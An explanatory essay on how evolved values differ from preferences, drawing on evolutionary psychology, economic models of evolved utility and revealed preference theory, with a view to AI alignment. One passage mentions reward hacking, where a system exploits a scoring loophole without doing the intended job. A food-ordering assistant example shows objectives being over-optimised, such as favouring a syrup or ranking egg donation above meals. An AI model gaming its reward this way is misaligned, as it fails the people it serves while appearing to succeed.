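# Values and preferences in evolved agents, and why the difference matters for AI alignment

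## What are values and preferences, and where does evolution come in?

An evolved agent is a living thing, such as a rat or a human being, whose body and nervous system are products of natural selection. It is born with evaluative tendencies. It likes some tastes and dislikes others, and it may guard its young or fear heights. Selection shaped these tendencies long before the agent was born, under conditions that may since have changed. The agent also ranks its current options, and that ranking may differ from what the tendencies favor. People use the words "value" and "preference" for both the tendencies and the ranking, often interchangeably. This ambiguity has practical consequences in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or would want, because engineers have to give a machine some stand-in for what people care about.

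Anna has told her doctor that she wants to be healthy, but at work she chooses cake over fruit. Like most people, she has a taste for sugar. The usual evolutionary explanation is that this taste spread among her ancestors because calories were scarce and sweet foods supplied them. It is unclear whether her statement or her choice better reflects what she wants.

If we go by her choice, Anna wants the cake. Other people can observe that choice, and economists call the ranking they infer from it (cake above fruit) a revealed preference. If we go by what she says, she wants to be healthy. A stated wish can cover things that no single choice tests, such as how she hopes to be living at seventy. If we go by her taste, she wants sugar. Her taste is a disposition, like a thermostat's setting, so she has it even while she sleeps, and she had it last Tuesday when she turned dessert down. Finally,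 people sometimes claim that Anna "really" wants to pass on her genes. That claim confuses a desire of Anna's with the fitness effect that shaped her taste, which is that ancestors who liked sweet food left more descendants. That effect is a fact about people long dead, and nothing in Anna has to correspond to it.

A person's choices, stated wishes and evolved tastes, and the effects of those tastes on fitness, can each change while the others stay the same. If the kitchen runs out of cake, Anna chooses something else, but her taste is the same. A bad blood test may change what she says she wants without weakening her craving for cake. The taste for sugar spread because it helped people have more children. If sugar now makes people less likely to have children, that effect has reversed, but Anna's tongue and brain still respond to icing as they did before.

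### Fitness, adaptation and the ancestral environment

Fitness is the expected contribution of a trait, or of its bearer, to later generations. Because the contribution is expected rather than actual, sharp eyesight is no less fit if lightning kills a sharp-eyed boy of fifteen before he has children. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides go further in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), assigning fitness only to genes and inherited designs, not to individuals. Helping relatives counts toward fitness, as having offspring does, because relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same inherited design. Biologists call the combined measure inclusive fitness.

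An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in past environments. According to Tooby and Cosmides, the trait must recur across generations and develop from inherited instructions interacting with stable features of the environment. Its genetic basis must also have spread through the population over evolutionary time because the trait dealt with a recurring problem in a way that propagated that basis better than rival designs did at the time. A taste for sugar plausibly qualifies. Anna's fondness for lemon icing probably doesn't, since our ancestors never encountered lemon icing. Her fondness looks like a by-product, a trait that accompanies an adaptation without having contributed to its spread. Other traits exist by chance.

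The taste works through a proxy, a detectable feature that stands in for something the agent cannot measure directly. Anna's tongue detects sweetness, which used to go along with calories, which used to go along with surviving long enough to reproduce. It cannot detect how many descendants a meal will bring her. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls such proxies "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Taste takes the place of natural selection when an animal spits out a bitter berry that would have poisoned it. Some sweet fruit is also poisonous, and an animal guided by sweetness will occasionally eat it. Selection removes designs that make such mistakes systematically, but a design can persist if its mistakes are rare or do little harm.

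So what an adaptation fits is a set of past regularities, and biologists need a name for that set. Popular accounts offer a place, usually the African savannah. Tooby and Cosmides reject this. For them the ancestral environment (their term is "environment of evolutionary adaptedness") is a statistical composite: all the properties of past surroundings that bore on a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and by how much they mattered to fitness. A simple sum, which is a gloss on their account and leaves out a good deal of population genetics, conveys the idea. Let p(e) be the frequency of circumstance e, and let w(T, e) and w(R, e) be the fitness in that circumstance of a trait T and of its rival R. Then T tends to spread when

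Σ p(e) × [w(T, e) − w(R, e)] > 0,

with the sum running over all the circumstances that ancestors met. A famine that came once in a generation can outweigh a thousand ordinary afternoons in such a sum, because the difference it made was so large. For the taste for sugar, the composite includes how often sweet things were nourishing, how often food ran short and how often sweet things were toxic. The colour of the soil drops out, unless it told somebody where the fruit was.

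Each adaptation therefore has its own ancestral environment. The conditions that shaped the eye are older than those that shaped the capacity for language, and different from them. Tooby and Cosmides use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human case, but they allow exceptions, such as the more recent ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

Tooby and Cosmides's best illustration is the avoidance of incest. Mating with close relatives reduces reproductive success because it brings together harmful recessive genes, but people can't directly perceive genetic relatedness. In ancestral conditions, children who grew up in close contact were usually siblings. The proposed adaptation, named after the anthropologist Edward Westermarck, uses that contact as a proxy for relatedness, so years of early intimacy dampen later sexual interest. On the Israeli collective farms called kibbutzim,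 adults raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and Tooby and Cosmides report that those children grew up without sexual interest in one another. Because the children were unrelated, avoiding each other did nothing to prevent inbreeding. The explanation depends on the ancestral link between childhood contact and kinship, and on the contact these children had, rather than on whether the behaviour helps anyone reproduce now. Tooby and Cosmides say only that the adaptation "appears to involve" a mechanism of this kind, so the case is better as an illustration of this kind of explanation than as proof that the mechanism exists.

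Critics objected that this way of talking treats the past as uniform and that nobody can observe the past. The first objection fails, because a composite can include as much variation as the past did. The second is stronger. Tooby and Cosmides reply, correctly, that the difficulty of studying past conditions doesn't justify substituting present ones. They add that adaptations carry information about the conditions that produced them. But anyone who infers past conditions from a trait and then uses those conditions to explain the trait needs independent evidence for them, and for many human tendencies there is little.

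### Carrying out an adaptation is different from pursuing fitness

Organisms need not be trying to raise their fitness, even though selection favoured whatever raised it. Tooby and Cosmides argued that assuming otherwise confuses the evolutionary process with the psychological mechanism. A later chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992), introduced the now widely used description of individual organisms as best thought of as adaptation-executers and not as fitness-maximizers. Their example is a woman who salts her eggs. Someone who thinks of organisms as fitness-maximizers will ask how the salt increases her fitness. It is more useful to ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how that mechanism was once suited to the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any. Past selection built the mechanism, but her behaviour now results from that mechanism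 and the presence of eggs and salt, and selection cannot separately intervene to correct it.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point familiar to people who worry about machine goals. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes the taste bud apart into its cause, its shape, its consequence and its meaning. The cause is a long run of ancestors who liked sugar, ate and reproduced. The shape is a molecular sensor wired to circuits that make the eater want more of the same. Among the consequences today may be weight gain and fewer children, the opposite of the regularity that built the sensor. As for what eating chocolate means to the eater, that is for the eater to decide. Only the shape is in the taste bud. (Yudkowsky asserts that sugar and fat were the scarcest critical foods fifty thousand years ago and offers no dietary data for it. The argument needs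 only the weaker premise that seeking sweetness used to pay.)

*Adaptation Executors*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, points out that if human taste pursued fitness, people on a diet too rich in calories and too poor in micronutrients should start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They mostly don't. This test is limited because adaptations can be conditional. A mechanism may raise or lower an appetite according to the state of the body, which makes it look as if it were pursuing a goal, but it responds only to the cues that selection happened to build in.

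The contrast holds even though a chess program only executes instructions and people still say that it tries to win. The program contains a component that scores positions by how good they are for winning, and it uses those scores to choose its moves, while taste has no component that counts descendants.

Even writers who know the slogan can easily fall into this confusion. In *Evolution and Ethics*, an essay on the ethics of AI, Dearnaley describes any evolved agent as an adaptation executor and, in the same paragraph, gives it a terminal goal (one it pursues for its own sake) of self-interest, understood as genetic fitness. Both cannot be literally true of Anna, because if she executes adaptations, her goals are things like warmth, company and cake rather than genetic fitness.

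### Reward, value and utility

Three technical terms complicate the vocabulary. Two of them come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error against a numerical score. The reward function is the rule that scores each state or action as it occurs. The value function gives the expected total of future reward from a state:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

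where s is the present state, the r's are the rewards to come, E stands for the expected amount given how the system behaves, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Imagine a robot whose reward function pays out only when it eats cake. Standing at the kitchen door earns it no reward, yet the door has a high value, because cake tends to follow.

In decision theory and economics, a utility function assigns numbers to options so that the options an agent prefers get higher numbers. This is possible only if the agent's preferences are consistent enough. For example, an agent that prefers cake to fruit, fruit to nuts and nuts to cake has no utility function. The numbers summarise the agent's ranking but don't show where it came from or whether it is good for the agent.

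"Value" therefore means different things in different fields. A psychologist may follow Shalom Schwartz, who, according to the summary in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), sees values as beliefs that are closely linked to emotion and guide the selection of actions. Anna's concern for health could count. To an economist, the value of the cake to Anna may be what she would give up to get it. In reinforcement learning, value is a forecast of reward. Specialists sometimes confuse these terms too. In reward hacking, a system finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the intended job. Heylighen places this loophole in the "value function", but in the standard vocabulary the fault usually lies in the reward function, so an engineer who took his description literally would usually repair the wrong part.

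Fitness and utility both assign numbers to alternatives, so they are also easy to merge. *Multilevel evolutionary developmental optimization (MEDO)* (2019) matches fitness functions with utility functions and selective pressures with preferences, and describes natural selection as "choice without a chooser". The parallel can be useful mathematically, but Anna's utilities rank the snacks in the kitchen, while fitness is a measure for comparing inherited designs across generations.

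### Working definitions, and why a designer of AI needs them

We can provisionally define an evolved value, or "value" for short, as an evaluative tendency whose form is explained by what promoted fitness in the ancestral environment. A preference is an agent's current ranking of options. On these definitions, Anna's taste for sugar is a value, while her choice and her stated wish are conflicting evidence about her preferences. The fitness effect helps explain the value but is neither a value nor a preference itself.

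Neither definition is settled. The definition of values depends entirely on origins, so it excludes a love of honesty that Anna got entirely from her grandmother, which many people would consider a clear example of her values. Heylighen defines values as "systematic preferences", which makes the difference between values and preferences much smaller. The definition of preference leaves open whether the cake or the conversation with the doctor reveals Anna's true ranking.

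Alignment research has mostly proceeded without settling what values are or how they differ from preferences. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, while 82% use preferences as a substitute for them. The first figure is uncertain, because pairs of annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defines value, which is not much more often than chance would predict. The second is partly a result of the sampling, because the papers all cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. Still, others have noticed the same habit. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a prevailing assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is thereby aligned with values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond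 Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, instead asks what "human values" would mean if evolutionary psychology defined them.

A designer has to choose what to base an objective on. Suppose an engineer builds an assistant that orders Anna's food, and tells it to get her what she wants. If the objective is based on her choices, the assistant will order the cake today and again tomorrow. If it is based on her stated wish, the assistant will order lentils, which might annoy her at four o'clock. An assistant that optimizes for her evolved taste might pass over cake for a syrup that no bakery sells, because the syrup scores higher. One that optimizes for the fitness effect would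 rate a meal only by how it affects the number of descendants she leaves, and might rank egg donation above any meal.

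## Why would natural selection produce values instead of a desire to reproduce?

Few people choose their meals by how many descendants each would bring, or would want an assistant to choose for them that way. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, point to the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other goods. This is puzzling because, if selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, the simplest design would seem to be an animal that wants descendants and works out how to get them. Such an animal would eat only because it understood that starving animals don't breed.

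Much of the formal work on this puzzle comes from economists, who ask which utility function selection would produce. By "utility" they mean whatever an individual's makeup leads it to like. They often write as if Nature chose the function for the individual, but this is shorthand. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, explain that they have in mind a population whose members inherit different utility functions. The function with the highest expected fitness eventually dominates, and calculating it directly is easier than following the population through the generations.

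### Offspring are too rare to learn from

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, imagines an individual who repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown odds, a problem known as a two-armed bandit. The options might be two valleys to forage in. Each visit yields some amount of food, and each amount of food leads to some expected number of offspring. The odds in these valleys are new to both the individual and its ancestors, but the link between food and offspring is old, so selection has had time to act on it.

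Robson proves that if an individual's utility from food matches the rate at which food produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb that involves no beliefs about probabilities does as well as any design could, whatever the odds in the valleys. Conversely, any rule that does this well for every possible set of odds must behave as if it contained that utility function. The individual's utility comes only from food, and the rule never refers to children.

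In a companion survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, Robson (2001) argues that an individual can't reliably judge valleys by counting its children instead of by food. It has only a few offspring in its life, and with so small a sample it will sometimes choose the wrong valley.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a worked example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has these odds reversed, so A is better. An individual who doesn't know this tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and flips a coin if they tie. A produces more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The options tie with probability 4/9, and the coin picks A in half of those cases, so the individual settles on A with probability 2/3. Individuals with an inherited liking for A have 5/3 offspring on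 average. Those who experiment average 14/9 once they have committed (calculated from the example), so their share of the population shrinks every generation.

Realistic differences are much smaller than the one between A and B. The following calculation is not Robson's, but it gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose that a baby has a 50% chance of reaching adulthood on one diet and a 52% chance on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, a researcher would need about

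(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

babies on each diet. An animal could settle for weaker evidence than a researcher would, but this doesn't help it much. A parent who somehow raised ten babies on each diet and then went with the better record would pick the better diet only about 54% of the time. Yet the difference is large from the standpoint of selection. A lineage with a taste for the better diet would have 4% more surviving children per generation, which compounds to about seven times as many after fifty generations. The descendants inherit the taste, and it responds at every meal, within seconds.

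Animals do learn well when the feedback is food. Robson describes a 1978 experiment in which Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor gave great tits a two-armed bandit problem. The birds gave up some food in the short run to find out which option was better, and they came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum.

This explains why selection would build in a liking for food, but not why it would build in likings at all instead of fixing behaviour directly. Part of Robson's answer is that likings take less to specify. With 100 possible meals there are 4,950 pairs, so fixing the right choice for each pair would take 4,950 instructions. Scoring the meals would take only 100 scores and a way to compare two of them.

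Fixed behaviour also can't use new information. In Robson and Robalino's foraging model, an individual divides its time among several foods, each of which it can look for in several places. If the chance of finding each food in each place had stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the whole routine, but those chances change. How much a given mix of foods contributes to having offspring stays the same. That includes the benefit of a balanced diet, which no individual could discover from its own few children. So in the best design, the individual inherits a liking for the right mix of foods and works out for itself where to find them.

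### A liking can make up for imperfect beliefs

An animal clever enough to understand how food leads to children might not need to learn this from having its own. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) therefore start with an agent that cares about reproducing and ask when it would be better off liking other things as well.

Their agent comes across an option, such as a meal that a rival is guarding, and either accepts or rejects it. The agent then succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, and fails otherwise. Its chance of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both chances vary from one situation to the next, and the agent estimates each from a noisy signal. Success gives it a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens next. We can think of y as the pleasure of eating. If y is zero, the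 agent cares only about success.

Let δ be the agent's estimate of how much accepting would improve its chances. The agent accepts when

y + δ > 0.

An agent with perfect knowledge would accept when the true improvement, Δ = p − q, is greater than zero. In the model, selection can adjust y but can't give the agent a separate way of interpreting the signals in each kind of situation. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the fitness-maximizing y satisfies

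E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0.

The agent is undecided when δ = −y. So the equation holds when accepting neither helps nor hurts on average across all the situations that leave the agent undecided. If accepting would help on average in those situations, agents who like the option slightly more will do better, and y will rise over the generations.

Therefore, if the agent reads its signals correctly, the best y is zero. An agent that desired only successful reproduction would beat every rival design. Natural selection would favor other likings only if the agent misreads its signals.

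In one of the paper's examples, rejecting the option always gives a 1/3 chance of success, while accepting gives a chance that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent knows the exact chance if it accepts. Its signal about rejecting is a random number between 0 and 1, which it treats as the true chance. Since that number averages 1/2, the agent tends to overestimate its chance of success from rejecting. If y is zero, it succeeds 50% of the time. The best y is 1/3, which raises the success rate to about 52.5%, while perfect knowledge would raise it to 55.6%. (The paper gives the best y; the success rates follow from its assumptions.) A crude, constant liking for the option therefore recovers a little under half of the success rate lost to the agent's ignorance.

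In this model, the evolved value is y, which the agent inherits and which stays the same across situations. The preference is how the agent ranks accepting and rejecting when y is added to its current beliefs. An agent that strongly likes meat will prefer to walk away from a carcass if it believes a lion is nearby, even though its liking for meat hasn't changed.

Selection might instead improve the agent's beliefs, which would make likings unnecessary, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that likings are much easier to adjust. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favour whichever group does better, however complicated the reasons. To build in the reasons, it would have to produce a brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels also assume that the agent interprets every signal by the same rule, and they show that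 if its situations vary enough, no single rule is good enough to make likings useless. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, and use it to stand in for the weaker claim that an animal's ways of processing information are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. That claim seems right for rats but less clearly right for people, who can learn about nutrition from their elders, a possibility the model leaves out.

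The best liking for a thing also needn't match how much good the thing does. Utility only changes a decision when the agent is close to undecided, so y corrects the agent's errors in those cases and can be a poor measure of the thing's average worth. Suppose that when the agent estimates an improvement of δ, the true improvement averages a + bδ, with a and b both positive. Then the best y is a/b. The smaller b is, the less informative the agent's estimate is, and the stronger the urge should be. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking. We can stop ourselves for only a few seconds, presumably because people seldom have reliable information that stopping would be a good idea.

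Their main application is temptation. An ancestor deciding whether to go hunting might have known a lot about this week's dangers, so it made sense for that decision to follow his beliefs. When the same ancestor had a cooked steak in front of him, he might have believed food was plentiful enough to skip it, but famines were hard to foresee and he was often wrong. A single liking for steak can't suit both decisions. If it is strong, he hunts when he shouldn't, and if it is weak, he skips the steak when he should eat it. His fitness is higher if he has a moderate liking for steak and also feels discomfort when he leaves one in front of him uneaten. The discomfort pushes him to eat the steak without pushing him to hunt.

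This implies that Anna might do well to avoid the bakery even on days when she knows she would resist the cake, because resisting is unpleasant. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that some such conflicts would have existed in the ancestral environment too, because the tendency to feel them raised fitness there. If they are right, not all of these conflicts come from having an old taste in a modern city, and a gap between what someone thinks best and what they feel drawn to doesn't show that anything has gone wrong with the underlying value.

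### Combining inherited and local information

Samuelson and Swinkels's agent misreads its signals, so its preferences can only reduce the harm from its mistakes. Rayo and Robson ask whether an agent that reasons correctly but lacks some of the facts could reach the best possible decision. They call the relevant information that has stayed the same over evolutionary time s. An example is that fatty food is a good source of energy. They call the information that the individual can observe on the spot t, such as the position and strength of an animal it is hunting. The individual never learns s, but s affected its ancestors' successes and failures, so its inherited utility function can reflect s.

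Two other designs would work in theory. If individuals knew s from birth, they could just want offspring and choose well. Or utility could depend on every possible local observation, so that the individual felt rewarded only for the best action in each case and was an automaton with nothing to figure out. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. People aren't born knowing that the fit between their immune system and a mate's affects their children's health, although they may find that compatible mates smell good. And unlike the automaton, people clearly draw conclusions from what they see.

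What remains is an individual with a fixed utility function who reasons about local facts. Rayo and Robson prove that such an individual can choose exactly as if it knew both s and t, given a utility function of the form

U = F + α(x, s),

where F is fitness, x is the individual's action, and α is an extra liking or dislike for the action itself. They also prove that, except in special cases, utility from fitness alone would not do.

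For example, suppose a forager has to decide how many baskets of nuts to store for the winter. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal number, which nobody knows. Ancestral winters point to 10 baskets, and this year's signs point to 6. Suppose the ancestral evidence is three times as precise, so the best estimate is (3 × 10 + 6)/4 = 9. A forager who cared only about fitness would go by this year's signs and store 6. A forager with the utility function

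U = F − 3(x − 10)²

feels uneasy about having a store that differs much from 10, weighs this against what it sees, and stores 9. It has never heard of the ancestral winters. (The formula is Rayo and Robson's and the nuts are an addition.)

The theorem holds only under several conditions. Higher readings of s and t must both indicate higher states of the world, as more frost indicates a longer winter. Each action must have diminishing returns. A higher state must increase the benefit of doing more, and if there are several actions, doing more of one must never reduce the benefit of doing more of another. This last condition is easy to violate, because an hour spent hunting is an hour not spent gathering. The individual must also draw the correct conclusions from local evidence. The theorem shows that inherited likings and local reasoning can together produce perfect decisions, but not how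 often they did.

The extra term matters more when the inherited information is precise compared with what the individual can find out. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although they cross many rivers and the total danger from rivers is greater. A hiker rarely has a good reason to approach a polar bear, whatever they know about it, but often has good reasons to cross a river, and these depend on the river. Rayo and Robson also cite experiments by Cook and Mineka (1989), in which monkeys were not born afraid of snakes but quickly learned to fear them by watching a frightened monkey. Teaching them to fear flowers this way was much harder. So a value can also be a tendency to acquire some preferences more easily than others.

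Both of these models leave a desire to reproduce in place. Samuelson and Swinkels's agent gets utility from success as well as from eating, and Rayo and Robson's gets utility from fitness as well as from its actions. The models give good reasons for selection to add values to a desire for offspring, but not to replace that desire with them. In Rayo and Robson's formula, though, the weight on fitness shrinks towards zero as the inherited information becomes overwhelmingly precise. The agent in Robson's bandit model has no desire for offspring at all, because it can already learn everything useful from food. A simpler reason also applies to most animals, since a rat, for example, presumably has no concept of a descendant and so can't want any.

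Robson and Samuelson add a complication that would apply even to a desire for fitness. Brain chemistry can only produce sensations up to a certain strength, and people choose unreliably between options whose rewards feel almost the same. So an individual will make fewer mistakes if its pleasure rises steeply over the range of outcomes it is likely to face and hardly changes elsewhere. When its circumstances change, the steep part has to move, and in their model it works best if the individual doesn't anticipate the shift. They offer this as an explanation for Schkade and Kahneman's 1998 finding that people expect to be significantly happier in California, even though people there are no happier than anywhere else.

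### Artificial learners with rewards that fitness selects

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion by building the agents. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out the optimal reward framework in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) and developed it in a longer paper with Jonathan Sorg in 2010. Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, later used it to propose a definition of human values.

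The framework has a learning agent, a distribution P of environments in which the agent might find itself, and a fitness function F, which scores the agent's whole history h after its life is over. The agent never sees F. It learns from a reward function r, which scores each moment as it occurs. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)],

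where "argmax" means that we try every reward function r in some set and keep the best. The expectation covers both the environments drawn from P and the histories that the agent might have in each of them when it learns from r. Since the agent's learning method is part of what produces h, a reward function that is best for one learner can be bad for another.

In one experiment, Singh and his colleagues put an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied between environments, so the agent had to learn where to go. Eating relieved its hunger for a single step, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it became thirsty again at random. Fitness counted only the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. The researchers searched through reward functions that could give a different score to each combination of hunger and thirst. The best ones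 penalised thirst as well as hunger, although thirst didn't appear in the fitness function. They produced fitter agents than rewards for relieving hunger alone.

Water was only useful as a means to food. An agent with unlimited time could have learned this from a reward for food alone, because its value function, which forecasts future reward, would eventually have given drinking a high value. This agent had a limited life and an imperfect learning method, so a direct reward for drinking saved it time. Samuelson and Swinkels explain the pleasure of eating in the same way, but with faulty beliefs as the problem instead of slow learning. However, the researchers themselves selected from a set of reward functions they had chosen, so the experiment shows which rewards would help such a learner, but not that evolution would find them.

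In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated evolution without specifying a fitness function. Agents lived in a world of 100 by 100 squares containing plants, predators, trees and walls. They reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and died if they starved or were caught by predators. Each agent inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, based on what the agent sensed, and its settings stayed fixed for the agent's life. An action network decided what the agent did. It started from inherited settings and then learned, making actions more likely if the score rose after them and less likely if it fell.

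Ackley and Littman compared how long populations with both evolution and learning took to die out with four others: evolution without learning, learning without evolution, random networks that never changed, and agents that moved at random. Populations with both evolution and learning tended to last the longest, and those with only learning outlasted those with only evolution. Ackley and Littman suggested that evolution can find a good way of evaluating situations more easily than a good way of acting in them. The evaluation "plants are good" is simple, while the movements that get an agent to a plant depend on where it is standing. Robson's count of 100 scores against 4,950 instructions illustrates much the same point. The five populations might rank differently in another simulated world, but the simulation shows that inherited evaluations can arise and guide learning without anyone designing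 them.

### Fitness and utility are different quantities

When selection has shaped an agent's utility function, it is easy to treat utility and fitness as the same thing. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, examines this idea as two claims. The first is that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order. The second is that the two concepts play the same role in their respective sciences, because natural selection favors the trait with the highest fitness and an economic agent chooses the action with the highest utility.

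Schulz accepts a restricted version of the first claim. An animal that prefers what is good for it biologically will tend to leave more offspring, so what animals prefer should often have some correlation with what benefits them biologically. In a species with culture, though, a preference for whatever is popular or entertaining can also spread, even if it lowers fitness.

He has more serious doubts about the second claim. Selection makes small improvements to what already exists, so it can get stuck on a design that is better than all similar designs but worse than a very different one. Economic theory, by contrast, assumes an agent who considers every available action and takes the best.

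Schulz's main objection is about measurement. Expected offspring mean the same thing before and after an animal changes its surroundings. If prairie dogs could respond to large swings in temperature by becoming hardier or by digging tunnels, a biologist could compare the fitness that results from each. Utility is harder to compare when preferences change. Suppose that Anna, tired of resisting cake, talks herself into preferring fruit. In the standard theory, utility numbers represent only one set of preferences, and their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can't tell from them alone whether she is more satisfied than before. We could give cake 100 and fruit 1 before the change, then fruit 1 and cake 0 after it, and this wouldn't mean that she is now less satisfied. To compare her utility before and after, we would have to assume, for instance, that everyone's favourite option counts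 as 1 and their least favourite as 0, or that utility measures some quantity of pleasure in the brain. Schulz thinks that such assumptions are reasonable in some cases and not in others.

He concludes that natural selection and economic choice lead to the same outcomes only if three conditions hold. Fitness and utility must rank the options identically. There must be a single utility function, or utility must have enough structure to allow comparisons between functions. The best nearby option must also be the best overall.

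The measurement objection does little to weaken the models, because they don't require comparing one agent's utility with another's. Samuelson and Swinkels compare agents with different likings by how often they succeed, and Singh and his colleagues compare reward functions by the fitness of the agents that learn from them. The objection does rule out reading the strength of someone's liking as a measure of fitness, but Samuelson and Swinkels had already ruled that out by showing that likings correct errors in close decisions.

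The risk that evolution gets stuck short of the best design affects some models more than others. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true benefit of an option never falls as the agent's estimate of it rises, which leaves a single peak that small mutations can climb. Rayo and Robson prove that some utility function would produce the best decisions, but they don't model the evolutionary process, so a series of small improvements might never reach that function. They also suggest that evolution may have arrived at this arrangement by a harmless accident of history, since other designs could in principle have done just as well.

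It is also unclear whether people have anything as unified as a utility function. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson overlooks several ideas from other evolutionary theories, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once they are taken into account. A mind could consist of many specialised mechanisms and rules of thumb, each with its own trigger. The argument from small samples would still apply, because one person has too few children for any of these mechanisms to learn from, but we would have no reason to expect their outputs to form one consistent ranking.

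The models' largest omission is culture. They mostly concern individuals who inherit their likings and learn alone. Rayo and Robson do sketch an extension in which an individual leans towards a choice it has seen another make, because that choice carries useful information about their shared surroundings. But among humans, a food can also become popular because a prestigious person eats it, whether or not it ever helped anyone to reproduce. The models give us a general reason to expect evolved values, but we can't use them to determine whether a particular liking is one.

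## How should preferences be defined?

In evolutionary models, utility is something inside an animal that selection can strengthen or weaken. Many twentieth-century economists tried to do without any such thing. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Paul Samuelson (1938) set out to explain what people buy without mentioning utility. We can see what Anna buys at the bakery without seeing into her head.

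### Choices and consistent rankings

Samuelson's approach, which economists later called revealed preference theory, rests on a consistency condition. If someone buys one thing when they could have afforded another, they must not buy the second when they could afford the first. In symbols, suppose that a person buys a basket of goods x at prices p, and a different basket y at prices p′. Then

if p·y ≤ p·x, it must be that p′·x > p′·y,

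where p·x is what x costs at prices p. Say Anna spends $4 on cake when fruit costs $3. She could have had the fruit, so she has revealed a preference for cake. If she spends $4 on fruit the next day while cake still costs $4, she violates the condition. If cake has gone up to $6, she doesn't.

This definition requires no guesses about anyone's mind, and it works as well for rats as for people. But the condition only makes sense if Anna's ranking stays the same between purchases. She might buy fruit on the second day because she had cake on the first, and we can't distinguish this from confusion by looking only at her purchases. We also can't learn from them how she ranks options she has never been offered.

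In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended the idea of a consistent ranking to gambles. Their result, as usually stated today, needs four conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, Anna prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers cake to fruit and fruit to nuts, she prefers cake to nuts. Continuity means that, given that ranking, some gamble between cake and nuts is as good to her as fruit for certain. Independence means that if she prefers cake to fruit, she also prefers a coin toss between cake and tea to a coin toss between fruit and tea, because the tea is the same in both.

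If Anna meets all four conditions, we can assign a utility u to each outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher

Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. To find the numbers, we might set the utility of cake at 1 and of nuts at 0. If she is indifferent between fruit for certain and a 70% chance of cake with a 30% chance of nuts, the utility of fruit is 0.7. These numbers carry more information than an order, since they show what risks she would take to get one thing instead of another. They don't show that she calculates anything. As Walasek and Brown (2023) explain in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, many economists treat people only "as if" they were maximizing utility, without claiming that utility is a mental state.

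People often violate these conditions. In Maurice Allais's 1953 problem, many people prefer a guaranteed one million to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of one million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to also prefer the 11% chance of one million.

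Walasek and Brown think completeness fails too. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates for a job. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown argue that there is no common scale for weighing 22 points of h-index against 3 points of teaching. The committee can rank the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but if it considers only these two people, it has to pick one of those standards. The university will still hire somebody, so anyone who infers preferences from choices will attribute to the committee a preference that none of its members had.

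### Reasons and beliefs behind a choice

Amartya Sen objected that a choice doesn't show the reason for it. In an example from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), a dinner guest who would like an apple takes nothing when only one is left in the bowl. If there were two, she would take one. Her choices fail the usual tests of consistency, because adding a second apple reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing, but she makes both choices out of politeness.

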